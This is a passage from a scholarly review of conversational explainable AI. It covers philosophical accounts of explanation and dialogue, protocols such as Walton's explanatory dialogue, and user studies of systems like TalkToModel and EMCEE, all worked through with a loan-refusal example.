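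Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging a language model's self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating these explanations as arguments for people to assess. In medicine, for example, the model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", but later concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Actionability is therefore required in addition to faithfulness, and the question of how to establish faithfulness remains.

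Whether an explanation needs to be faithful seems to depend on what the user is trying to act on. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results. If the argument holds up, it hardly matters whether it describes what happened inside the model. A loan applicant does need a faithful explanation, because the model's score decides the outcome, and paying off a debt won't change that score if it doesn't depend on the debt.

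Showing people arguments on both sides may also protect them less than Herrewijnen and colleagues hope. When Palta and colleagues showed people an argument for and an argument against the same answer, ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points while ratings of wrong answers barely changed. People separated right from wrong less clearly than they had with no arguments. Doctors can check the arguments against more information than these raters could, so a trial with real diagnoses might turn out better. Herrewijnen and colleagues call for experiments of this kind but don't report any.

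### Justifying the decision

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an automated decision are owed a justification instead of an explanation. They draw on the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it for a disease he may have. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other people at risk.

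Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons but fail to do so. A justification only has to give normative reasons, which people can provide without knowing what happened inside the model. Babic and colleagues compare this with appeals in American federal courts, where an appeal judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to work out what motivated the trial judge. People also trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it.

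They add that transparency does not guarantee fairness. Suppose a simple and fully transparent algorithm allocates donated organs on sensible medical grounds, but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. A faithful explanation would show patients this rule without making it acceptable, so they would trust the algorithm less.

This is a good reason to demand justifications, but a weaker reason to give up explanations. In the sports car example, the faithful explanation exposed the arbitrary rule. Babic and colleagues also admit an exception to their legal comparison: an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. The actual cause of a decision matters when it is corrupt or discriminatory, and a respectable reason supplied afterwards can hide it. A lender could justify almost any refusal by pointing to a missed payment, even if the model had relied on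 something else.

They propose examining outcomes as well as reasons. They imagine a queue of 100 patients for a transplant, in which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 younger black patients in good health. This ranking would be hard to justify whatever the algorithm had computed. Such checks can reveal a pattern across many people, but they are much less likely to catch a single arbitrary decision. A refused applicant also can't learn from them what to change.

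### Explaining as communication

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) rejects the idea that an explanation has to reveal the inner process behind a decision. She follows the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom people construct their own understanding from what others communicate, without receiving or having access to the others' thoughts. When someone asks a colleague to explain a decision, the colleague gives reasons that fit the question, without describing their brain activity. Esposito thinks people apply a double standard when they accept this from one another but demand that a machine expose its workings.

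On her account, an explanation is a reformulation that gives the user something to work with. It succeeds if the user understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate". Different users will need different explanations of the same decision, and the process that produces them can be separate from the one that made the decision. This removes the dilemma, because an explanation no longer has to match a computation that nobody can follow. It also makes post-hoc methods look less like a poor substitute for transparency and more like how people normally explain things.

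But a false explanation can easily meet the new standard. An applicant who reads the story about debts can understand it, respond to it and object to it. The persuasive arguments for wrong answers would often pass too, since readers could make sense of them. Esposito accepts that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the results properly, and she leaves that problem to work on responsible AI. But she wants explanations to let users verify and contest what a machine has done. To do that, an explanation seems to need some connection with what the machine actually did, even if nobody opens the black box.

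The comparison with people also leaves out some of what makes human explanations useful. A colleague who gives a false reason may have to defend it later to someone who remembers it. The refused applicant could write back, "I have no debts." If the lender had to rerun the application with the debts removed and report the result, the applicant would see immediately that the stated reason was false. But if the lender could just give another plausible reason, the exchange could continue until the applicant gave up, without either side getting closer to the rule about recent moves.

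## Dialogue: explanation as an exchange between two parties

Some psychologists and philosophers would say that this whole correspondence is the explanation, although it is natural to describe it as the lender explaining and the applicant reacting. They would consider the explanation complete only when it has resolved the applicant's question.

The psychologist Denis Hilton made this case in 1990, in work that Miller's survey draws on. Hilton observed that explaining takes two people, because someone always explains something to someone else. Finding the causes of an event is only the first step. The explainer must then decide which causes to mention, and the right choice depends on what the listener already knows and finds puzzling. Hilton concluded that explanations follow the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had summarised in four maxims:

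- quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for
- quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more
- relation: be relevant
- manner: be clear, brief and orderly

The story about debts breaks the maxim of quality. "You did not meet our criteria" gives too little information, and the full list of weights gives most applicants too much. "We would have approved you without the recent move" follows all four maxims if the applicant is comparing herself with her long-settled neighbour, but not if she is comparing herself with her sister, who also moved recently. The lender's records do not show which comparison she is making, so the lender can find out only by asking her or letting her ask.

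Grice's maxims describe what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker, but speakers are not always cooperative. The story about debts is convincing because the applicant assumes the lender is following the maxim of quality.

### Walton's explanation dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. He separates explanation from argument by asking whether the listener already accepts the statement. Nobody doubts that a cow can digest grass, so a speaker who describes the cow's digestive enzymes is explaining. If the listener doubted it, the speaker would have to argue. *Combining explanation and argumentation in dialogue* warns that people who confuse the two may mistake sound reasoning for a fallacy.

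For an explanation to succeed, Walton requires several things to be in place at the start:

- The two parties are cooperating in a dialogue with some shared goal.
- The listener asks a question, such as why or how something happened.
- Both accept that it did happen.
- The speaker knows something about it that the listener does not.
- The speaker has some idea of how the listener sees the matter, which he calls empathy.

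An expert must also use language the listener can follow. The loan refusal meets most of these conditions, although a lender that wants to protect its model may not share the applicant's goal.

Empathy is the hardest condition for a computer to meet. MYCIN could display the rules that led to a diagnosis, which Walton would call a trace explanation, but a list of rules may not help someone who lacks the medical knowledge built into the program. He contrasts this with a deep explanation, which starts from what the user knows. He also describes EDGE, a program by the computer scientist Alison Cawsey, which had a "what?" button for users who were lost but could not say why. When a user pressed it, the program would guess what had gone wrong and try to repair it.

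The speaker succeeds by giving a chain of reasoning that ends in the fact to be explained. The listener must understand every premise and step, and must come to understand what they asked about. None of these conditions requires the premises to be true. Walton bases understanding on what the parties have accepted in the dialogue, because their private beliefs are hard to establish. An applicant who accepts that her debts are high and can see why a lender would care about them has met every condition for the listener.

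### Stopping an endless "why?"

Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, summarise Walton's later work, which describes explanatory dialogue as a game with permitted moves. The explainer states something that both sides accept, and the other party asks for an explanation. The explainer either attempts one or admits to having none. The other party then says they understand or asks for more.

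People can say they understand when they do not, and Walton warns that a feeling of understanding can mislead. The later system therefore allows a shift to an examination, in which the explainer tests the other party's understanding. This is forward simulation again, carried out inside the conversation. If the applicant wrongly predicted that the lender would approve her debt-free friend, the lender would know the explanation had failed.

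A persistent questioner could still answer every explanation with another "why?". The explainer can end the chain by admitting to having no further explanation, or the questioner can by claiming to understand. But these moves alone would not stop an explainer from giving circular explanations forever.

Arioua and Croitoru add a rule against this. Their extended system keeps a list of everything the questioner has asked about and does not yet understand, and the explainer cannot use anything on the list to explain something else. If the lender blamed the refusal on a weak application, it could not then cite the refusal to explain why the application was weak. Neither party can make the same reply to the same move twice. They prove that the dialogue must end under these rules if the explainer has a limited number of explanations.

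The proof does not guarantee that the ending will be satisfying. If the applicant asks why her recent move counts against her, the lender might say that people who had just moved repaid less often in the past. If she asks why they repaid less often, the lender might have to admit that it does not know. The chain has then reached the limit of the lender's knowledge, and knowing where that limit is helps the applicant.

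Arioua and Croitoru count a dialogue as successful when the list is empty, though they concede that nobody can be sure the questioner has understood. For simplicity, they leave aside the illusion of understanding. They also forbid the questioner to withdraw a claim to understand. Many participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues would have had to break this rule, because they rated their understanding lower after seeing their test results.

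### A model built from transcripts

These systems came from theory, so their moves need not match what people do. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from 398 recorded explanation dialogues instead:

| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of the US Supreme Court | 145 |
| Interviews by journalists | 118 |
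| Conversations with chatbots | 85 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 |

The researchers labelled each passage by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument. They then grouped the labels and drew a diagram of the states a dialogue can be in and the moves between them.

A dialogue can open with a question or an argument. After a question, the explainer either gives an explanation or asks what the questioner means. The questioner can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument, in which the other party agrees or replies with a counterargument. The dialogue can end there or return to explanation, and this cycle can repeat many times. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

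Every type of dialogue except the Reddit sessions ended most often with an explanation. The questioner had often acknowledged an earlier point, but Madumal and colleagues found no case in their data where anyone examined them on it, as in Walton's test. It is hard to tell from the transcripts how many of the questions were resolved, because people may stop asking when they understand or when they run out of time or patience.

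The choice of sources also affected the result. More than a third of the dialogues came from a court, where people are expected to argue, while the conversations with chatbots contained hardly any arguments. But one of those chatbots was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, and the other was an entrant in a 2016 chatbot contest, so people may have argued less because the chatbots could barely sustain an argument. None of the sources consists of people asking about automated decisions that affect them.

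In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested the model with 14 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. Players compete to build railway routes, so it helps to know where an opponent is heading. A program predicted this from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and each player could discuss its predictions in a chat window. The players thought they were chatting with the program, but a hidden researcher wrote the messages.

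In one exchange, the agent predicted that the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and the agent described a path from there to Houston. The player disagreed and said the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent accepted this, adding that the opponent was now looking at El Paso. The conversation had turned from explanation to argument and ended in agreement, although the opponent may simply have changed his plans.

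Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the model. The other five broke its rules because people did two things at once, such as asking a follow-up question and starting an argument before they had received an answer. The high figure partly reflects the study's setup, because the hidden researcher followed the model and ended any dialogue in which a player made a move the rules did not allow. Madumal and colleagues showed that players would accept this structure, but did not measure whether it helped them understand the predictions.

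### Asking for a different explanation

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* sets out a more detailed protocol for systems that classify things by readable rules. Its running example is a program that identifies styles of beer. The program has classified a beer as Blanche, and the user can respond with five kinds of request:

| Request | What the user asks | Reply |
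|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is it Blanche? | Its colour is pale and its bitterness is low |
| Why not | Why is it not stout? | It would be if it were black and very bitter |
| Detail | How bitter is "high"? | Between 47 and 250 on the program's scale |
| Clarification | What is bitterness? | A harsh, acrid taste |
| Alternative | Is there another explanation? | The next most relevant one, if there is one |

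The program ranks its possible explanations by relevance and gives the highest-ranked one first. If the user is not satisfied and asks for an alternative, the program removes that explanation from its list of accepted explanations and offers the next one. For each explanation, the user can ask once for the detail and the definition of each feature. At the end, the user accepts or rejects the classification, and the explanations still on the list are the ones that suited this user.

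This procedure avoids two problems. The program's top-ranked explanation may not be the one the user finds most helpful, and showing all possible explanations at once could break Grice's maxim of quantity. When the researchers tried the protocol with users, they received many requests for alternatives. They take this as evidence that systems should offer varied explanations, though it could also mean the first explanations were poor.

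The beer example unintentionally shows how an alternative explanation can satisfy a user without informing them. The user asks why the beer is not a porter, and the program replies that it would be if it were brown. The user asks for another explanation, and the program says the beer would be a porter if it were brown and had "session" strength. If the first answer was right, changing the colour was enough, so the second answer only adds an unnecessary condition. The imaginary user then says they trust the prediction.

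The protocol also treats an objection as a request for a different explanation, so the user cannot challenge the data, for instance by saying that someone measured a beer's bitterness wrongly. That may not matter much with beer, but an applicant needs to be able to challenge a mistake in their file.

### The loan refusal in eight turns

The applicant could get further with a dialogue that combined these moves. Suppose she moved 14 months ago and wants to know why the lender approved her sister, who has the same income and also moved recently. The lender cannot discuss her sister's file, but it can run the model again on altered versions of the applicant's own details:

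| Turn | Move | Content | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why-not question (applicant) | Why did the lender refuse her when someone with her income and a recent move got a loan? | |
| 2 | Counterfactual explanation (lender) | With no missed payment, she would have scored 1.0 instead of 0.2, which is enough | The missed payment can account for the difference between her and her sister |
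| 3 | Objection (applicant) | She has paid all her bills | |
| 4 | Counterargument (lender) | The file shows an unpaid phone bill from March, which she can dispute if it is wrong | Which record the lender used, and that she can challenge it |
| 5 | Concession and request for an alternative (applicant) | She finds the bill, and asks what else would have changed the decision | |
| 6 | Alternative explanation (lender) | Without the recent move, she would have scored 1.2 | One missed payment does not rule her out |
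| 7 | Request for detail (applicant) | How long does a move count as recent? | |
| 8 | Detail (lender) | For two years | She can expect approval in ten months if nothing else changes |

A single message about the recent move would have been accurate but would have puzzled her, because her sister had moved too. One about the missed payment would have answered her question without telling her what to do next. A long letter could have included both, along with the phone bill and the two-year rule. But the lender could not have known that she would compare herself with her sister or doubt the missed payment. To be sure of covering these points, it would have had to answer questions that most applicants would never ask.

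The objection in turn 3 could also have changed the decision. If the phone company had mistakenly recorded the bill as unpaid, correcting the file would have raised her score to 1.0 and got her the loan.

The lender could then examine her, as Walton's later system allows, by asking what would happen if she missed another payment before reapplying. She knows the first one lowered her score by 0.8 points. If a second had the same effect, her expected score would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and the lender would refuse her again. She could not have worked this out from a message that mentioned only the move. But she has also learned two of the model's three weights, so the dialogue worsens the tension Barocas and colleagues identified between explaining a model and keeping it secret.

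### Building an explanation together

In all these models, the parties take turns and choose from a fixed set of moves. Some linguists, psychologists and computer scientists think this leaves out much of what people do when they explain. They describe explanation as a social practice in which both sides build understanding together, which they call co-construction.

On this account, the explainer watches for signs of how well the other person is following, such as a question, a pause or a puzzled look, and adjusts the explanation. This is called scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks they could not manage alone. The adult gives just enough support for the child to take the next step, and withdraws it as the child improves. Walton's empathy condition requires something similar, but here the explainer has to keep revising their idea of what the other person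 understands, because a profile of the user's age and expertise drawn up before the conversation cannot show what the user has grasped during it.

What needs explaining can also change during the exchange. A job seeker might ask why an algorithm has recommended an unusual combination of training courses. At first she may want a justification to help her decide whether to accept the advice. As she learns more about the jobs involved, she may care more about which course to take first. The loan applicant similarly began with a comparison and ended up wanting a date. A turn-taking protocol lets the lender answer both of her questions, but it does not show the lender that the second has become more important to her.

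There is evidence that this kind of monitoring matters. Clark and Krych had pairs of people build Lego models, with one person giving the instructions. Pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. The benefit could be much smaller for explanations, because understanding a decision is different from following assembly instructions.

Social roles also affect the exchange. Someone who has asked for an explanation comes under pressure to show that they have understood it, so a polite "I see" is weak evidence of understanding. This pressure may be lower with a machine. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

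Co-construction is still a research framework, and its hardest parts are unsolved. A system would need to infer from a person's behavior what they understand, compare that with what they need to understand, and decide what to say next. In a typed conversation it has little evidence to work with, since it cannot see a puzzled look.

### Whether doctors want explanations

*Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanatory dialogue is the wrong model for doctors who question a diagnostic AI system. In its example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The system diagnoses a form of anaemia in which the immune system destroys red blood cells. The doctor asks why the illness could not be acute leukaemia, and the system replies that leukaemia would not account for two of her blood results.

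By Walton's own test, the doctor is asking for an argument, because the diagnosis is still in doubt. The doctor wants a justification for the diagnosis, and ultimately a true diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues take understanding to include the ability to reason correctly about similar cases, such as a man with the same symptoms. The doctor may need to consider such cases to weigh the evidence, or have the system clarify a technical term, but only as a means of finding out what is wrong with this woman.

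Bodlović and colleagues add that understanding may be too low a standard for medicine. Some philosophers hold that people can gain understanding from a false theory, as physicists do from Newton's account of gravity. If so, a false diagnosis could help a doctor make sense of the symptoms. They would therefore usually treat the exchange as an inquiry, a type of dialogue that aims to establish the truth.

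One reply is that a dialogue can contain both explanation and argument, as the transcripts show. This addresses the order of the moves but not the purpose of the exchange, which is Bodlović and colleagues' main concern. A better reply is that the doctor will have other patients. Bodlović and colleagues imagine a system that happens to be right about one patient but would be wrong about anyone with different symptoms, and they suggest that the doctor treating that patient might not care. But she should care if she plans to use the system again. To discover the problem, she would have to ask about similar cases, which they think is more a task for engineers.

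Their objection is weaker for the loan applicant. She knows that the lender refused her, and she wants to know what caused the refusal and how to avoid another. An explanatory dialogue suits this purpose, but if she disputes the phone bill or complains that the rule about recent moves is unfair, she too needs a justification.

### False answers that follow the rules

A more basic difficulty is that a dialogue changes how an explanation is delivered without making it more accurate. The lender could tell the story about debts over eight turns as easily as in one letter. If the applicant asked for detail, the lender could say that her debts must stay below a third of her income. If she asked for an alternative, it could name her credit card balance. These replies are not circular and do not contradict each other. If the applicant then said that she understood, Arioua and Croitoru's list would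 be empty and the dialogue would count as a success.

A longer exchange does give her more chances to detect a false explanation. The lender has to keep more statements consistent, and some may be about facts she can check, such as her own card balance. But she can't check how those facts affect her score, because only the lender can run the model.

The beer protocol largely avoids this problem because its explanations come from a classifier with readable rules. There is no such safeguard when a language model explains its own answers, and its reply to a follow-up question may either correct an earlier mistake or add a plausible justification for it.

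Faithfulness therefore requires a further rule, such as one that makes the lender rerun its model before answering and keep a record that an auditor can check. The dialogue would still be useful because the applicant's questions, unlike the audit, would determine which of the many possible reruns the lender carried out.

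## Conversational explanation put to the test

Software can enforce such a rule by running the model each time a user asks a question. Practitioners were asking for such systems before chatbots became common. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 regular users of LIME, SHAP or similar methods for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022). Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-five wanted to hold a conversation about a model's predictions, and 24 raised the idea before the interviewers did. Many imagined it would be like asking a colleague to justify a diagnosis.

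They also wanted to know how far to trust the answers. Twenty-four of the 26 said the system should state how accurate each explanation is, and one complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method, so most could not have judged an explanation's accuracy themselves. The interviews are good evidence of what frustrated practitioners but weaker evidence that dialogue would help, because the interviewees were mostly describing a system they had never used.

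### From a question to an answer

Several of the same researchers then built TalkToModel. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it answers typed questions about a model that classifies rows of a table, such as patients' records:

1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language.
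2. The program picks an explanation method that suits the command.
3. It runs that method on the model.
4. It inserts the results into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

Suppose the lender installed such a system and the refused applicant typed, "Would you have approved me if I hadn't moved?" The language model would turn this into a command to change "recent move" from yes to no and predict again. The program would run the lender's model on the altered record, get a score of 1.2, and report that the lender would have approved her. If she then asked, "And without the missed payment instead?", the program would use the earlier conversation to identify the record she meant.

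In Slack and colleagues' example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were ten points higher. The program replies that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%. Both figures come from running the diabetes model, so the language model cannot invent them.

### Where faithfulness can be lost

The answer can still mislead if the program mistranslates the question. The best version of TalkToModel translated between 63.5% and 76.8% of test questions into exactly the right command, depending on the dataset. The share fell to between 24.1% and 51.2% for questions that combined operations in a way absent from the language model's training data. Exact matching is a strict standard, and current language models would probably do much better than the small ones of 2022. But the program allows only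 valid commands, so a mistranslated question can produce a fluent and accurate answer to a different question. TalkToModel makes such mistakes easier to spot by including in its answer what it calculated, such as that the figures cover patients over 30.

The choice of method also matters, because LIME and SHAP can rank the same features differently. When a user asks which features were important, TalkToModel runs LIME at four settings and a version of SHAP. It then makes small random changes to the features that each explanation ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features move the prediction most. This test resembles the deletion test and finds the most faithful of the five explanations by one measure, though all five could still be poor. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that some methods give different results when run twice, so a user who repeated a question might get a different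 answer.

Finally, the wording can be stronger than the numbers support. Ready-made sentences prevent most of this, but someone still has to set the cutoffs for terms like "highly important". In the diabetes example, the program applies that term to BMI, which has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features. That seems reasonable.

A language model that answers only from its own account skips the middle two steps. It could tell the applicant, in the same words as TalkToModel, that she would have got the loan if she had not moved recently, even though nobody had changed her record and rerun the model. She could not tell the difference from the chat window. The experiments on self-explanations showed that such answers are unreliable in any single case.

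Many systems could combine the two approaches by having a language model run explanation methods and then describe the results freely. The description may then be wrong even though the calculation is real. The lender's chatbot might correctly report a score of 1.2 but add that people who move often have unstable finances, even though the lender's model contains no such reasoning. Lakkaraju and colleagues foresaw the choice between free text, which is flexible but unpredictable, and scripted replies, which are dependable but rigid and laborious to write.

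### Looking things up

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five similar questions with the other, and could always choose "Could not determine".

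| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning specialists | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning specialists | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

Health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel, compared with 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

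These differences are large, but the questions tested whether people could find information, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could just ask. Participants could use the tool throughout, so the study cannot show whether they could have predicted the model's decisions afterwards.

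People's preferences did not always match their results. The specialists were right on every question they answered with TalkToModel, but only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future, compared with 73.3% of the health workers. One specialist said he would almost always rather examine the data himself than get an answer within seconds.

### Three kinds of follow-up

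TalkToModel leaves it to users to think of the next question. Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, propose the Intent Fulfilment Framework, which tries to anticipate it. The framework starts from the user's purpose, such as understanding a decision or finding out how to change it, and links each purpose to likely questions and suitable explanations. It then allows three kinds of follow-up:

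- complement: more information that helps the user make sense of the explanation
- replacement: a different explanation instead
- validation: a second explanation that checks the first

For example, a rejected loan applicant might see a feature attribution and ask for help reading it. She might then ask what to change, receive a counterfactual, and check it against similar past applications.

Validation comes closest to the rule that the lender must check its answers, but the framework's checks are fairly weak. The framework would let a user validate one feature attribution against another from a different algorithm. The two could agree and both be unfaithful, or disagree without either being wrong. The system could check a counterfactual better by making the suggested change and running the model again.

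Wijekoon and colleagues tested the framework with 54 people who played loan applicants. A chatbot gave 25 of them one explanation per question, while the other 29 could also follow up. The second group spent an average of 18 minutes on the study, compared with 13 for the first, and its answers to six questions from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale were mostly more positive.

Wijekoon and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. They also compared the number of people who gave each answer rather than the percentage, although the follow-up group had four more members. The largest problem is that everyone in the follow-up group received extra written notes on the charts. Several people in the other group complained that the explanations were too technical, so the notes alone might have raised the ratings. The researchers also did not test what either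 group had understood.

### Explaining heatmaps to newcomers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested understanding as well as opinions in *Conversational Explanations*. Their 60 participants came from fields such as business, psychology and biology, and none had been involved in XAI research. Each saw an image classifier's decisions explained with heatmaps from one of four methods, including LIME and SHAP. Twenty discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had built for this purpose. Another 20 talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was based on, and the remaining 20 studied the explanations alone for 15 minutes.

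Before and after this session, participants looked at five images that three classifiers had labelled identically. They had to decide from the explanations alone which classifier would be most accurate on new images. The true accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

The groups differed significantly in how much they improved at choosing the right classifier (p = .007), and EMCEE's group improved most. The reported statistics imply that group accounted for about 18% of the variation in improvement after controlling for explanation method, a large effect by the usual conventions. But this estimate is rough because each combination of group and method had only five participants. EMCEE's users also reported better understanding and more trust in the explanations.

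This is some of the best evidence that conversation helps, and it suggests that the quality of the conversation matters, since LLaVA-1.5 could chat too. It is less clear that the back-and-forth itself helped. The people who studied alone had no extra material to answer their questions, so a well-written guide might have worked as well.

The test was also limited by its images, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that the more accurate classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations. A participant could therefore do well by learning to trust the classifier whose highlights looked most reasonable. This habit is risky because a method such as guided backpropagation can highlight sensible outlines whatever the network has learned.

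Unlike TalkToModel, EMCEE answers from a description of the classifier and the explanation method, and never runs the classifier. The researchers trained it on conversations generated by LLaVA-1.5, using a second program to filter out false statements. That program was 79.5% accurate on statements it had not seen before. EMCEE may be good at teaching people to read a heatmap, but it could only guess what the classifier would do with part of the image covered.

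An earlier experiment, reported in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), avoided some of these weaknesses by having XAI experts secretly pose as the AI system and answer participants' questions. Zhang and colleagues report that this significantly improved participants' comprehension, trust and decisions. The result shows that good answers can help, though a human expert may also notice misunderstandings that a chatbot would miss.

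### The same explanations in two forms

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers need to give everyone the same explanations and change only how people get them. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju came close to this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), where 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They could then change their decisions.

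One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, in different forms:

- a dashboard with a tab for each method
- a simple chat in which users chose questions by clicking buttons
- a guided chat that also steered users towards the factors behind their first decision
- a chat run by GPT-4, which accepted free text, called on the same methods and explained the results in its own words

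He and colleagues conclude that chat can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their statistical tests do not support this. People who used the dashboard, simple chat or guided chat did not differ significantly on questionnaires about how well they felt they understood the system. One of three measures of trust, covering how understandable and predictable the system seemed, was higher in these three groups than in the group without explanations. But it did not differ significantly between the dashboard and either chat.

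They also tested understanding by comparing the three features each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking. Users of the simple and guided chats scored no better than dashboard users, and users of the GPT-4 chat scored significantly worse than all three groups. However, participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI system but disagreed with it would also have scored badly. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that users of the GPT-4 chat weighed the applications differently from the AI system than that they misunderstood it.

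The results for people's decisions were clearer:

| Explanations | Final accuracy | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Stood firm when right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Simple chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Guided chat | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last column measures resistance to overreliance. People without explanations kept a correct answer more than half the time when the AI system contradicted it. Those given any form of explanation did so much less often, and users of the GPT-4 chat hardly ever did. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group. The AI system was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had at most three chances to resist wrong advice, but the differences are large enough that the pattern is probably real.

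None of this made final decisions significantly more accurate. Participants with the GPT-4 chat spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those without explanations, and were one percentage point more accurate. Both groups would have done better by accepting every prediction.

He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth made people overconfident, and that fluent conversation strengthened it. This is plausible, but they did not measure the illusion directly. Users of the GPT-4 chat may also have deferred to the AI system because they were tired or because the chatbot was persuasive. The researchers later added the comparison with GPT-4 to the planned study, so it particularly needs repeating.

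### Correcting a faulty model

A user who understands a model should be able to notice where it goes wrong. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. The model was readable, and every participant could see charts of how each feature affected its predictions.

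The 42 participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each. For help with the charts, one group could question a chatbot that was built on an OpenAI language model and could consult the prediction model. The other group had a fixed list of questions and answers on similar topics. Everyone then made new predictions without this help and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and where it made large errors.

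| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | Difference due to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 | p = .64 |
| Correct answers about the model | 50% | 47% | p = .63 |
| Correct answers about its errors | 34% | 31% | p = .55 |

Participants predicted rentals significantly better than the faulty model, whose average error was 120.56. But the chatbot gave them no detectable advantage on any of the three measures. If the groups were about the same size, each difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

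An experiment with 42 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, so Kruschel and colleagues are too confident when they doubt that many more participants would change this result. Participants also used the assistance only modestly, and the readable model may have left them little to ask. Some of their success could have come from common sense, since most people know that strong winds discourage cycling. The experiment also had no group without assistance, so it cannot show whether either kind helped. Kruschel and colleagues present it as a preliminary study and plan to add such a group.

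### What has been shown so far

Conversation seems to help less as the alternative improves. It helped when the alternative was searching a complicated dashboard or having nobody to answer questions. When the alternative offered the same explanations or similar guidance in writing, as in the studies by He and colleagues and Kruschel and colleagues, chat did not clearly improve tested understanding or final accuracy. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this pattern is only suggestive.

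None of these experiments tested whether dialogue helps people dispute an incorrect record or catch a false explanation. In all of them, participants discussed someone else's case or an imaginary one, and the researchers did not plant false explanations to see whether participants would detect them by asking questions.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which participants completed three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained deliberately planted, plausible errors. The researchers logged each participant's actions and measured how much of the false information ended up in the finished work. A similar experiment could plant false reasons for a model's decisions and let only half of the participants ask follow-up questions.

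### Timing, tone and repair

Most of these studies treat conversation as a way of delivering explanations. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the conversation is itself part of the explanation. They say people's understanding depends on when an explanation comes, its tone, how it draws on earlier exchanges, and whether the speaker repairs misunderstandings. They argue from three scenarios adapted from earlier research and report no experiment of their own.

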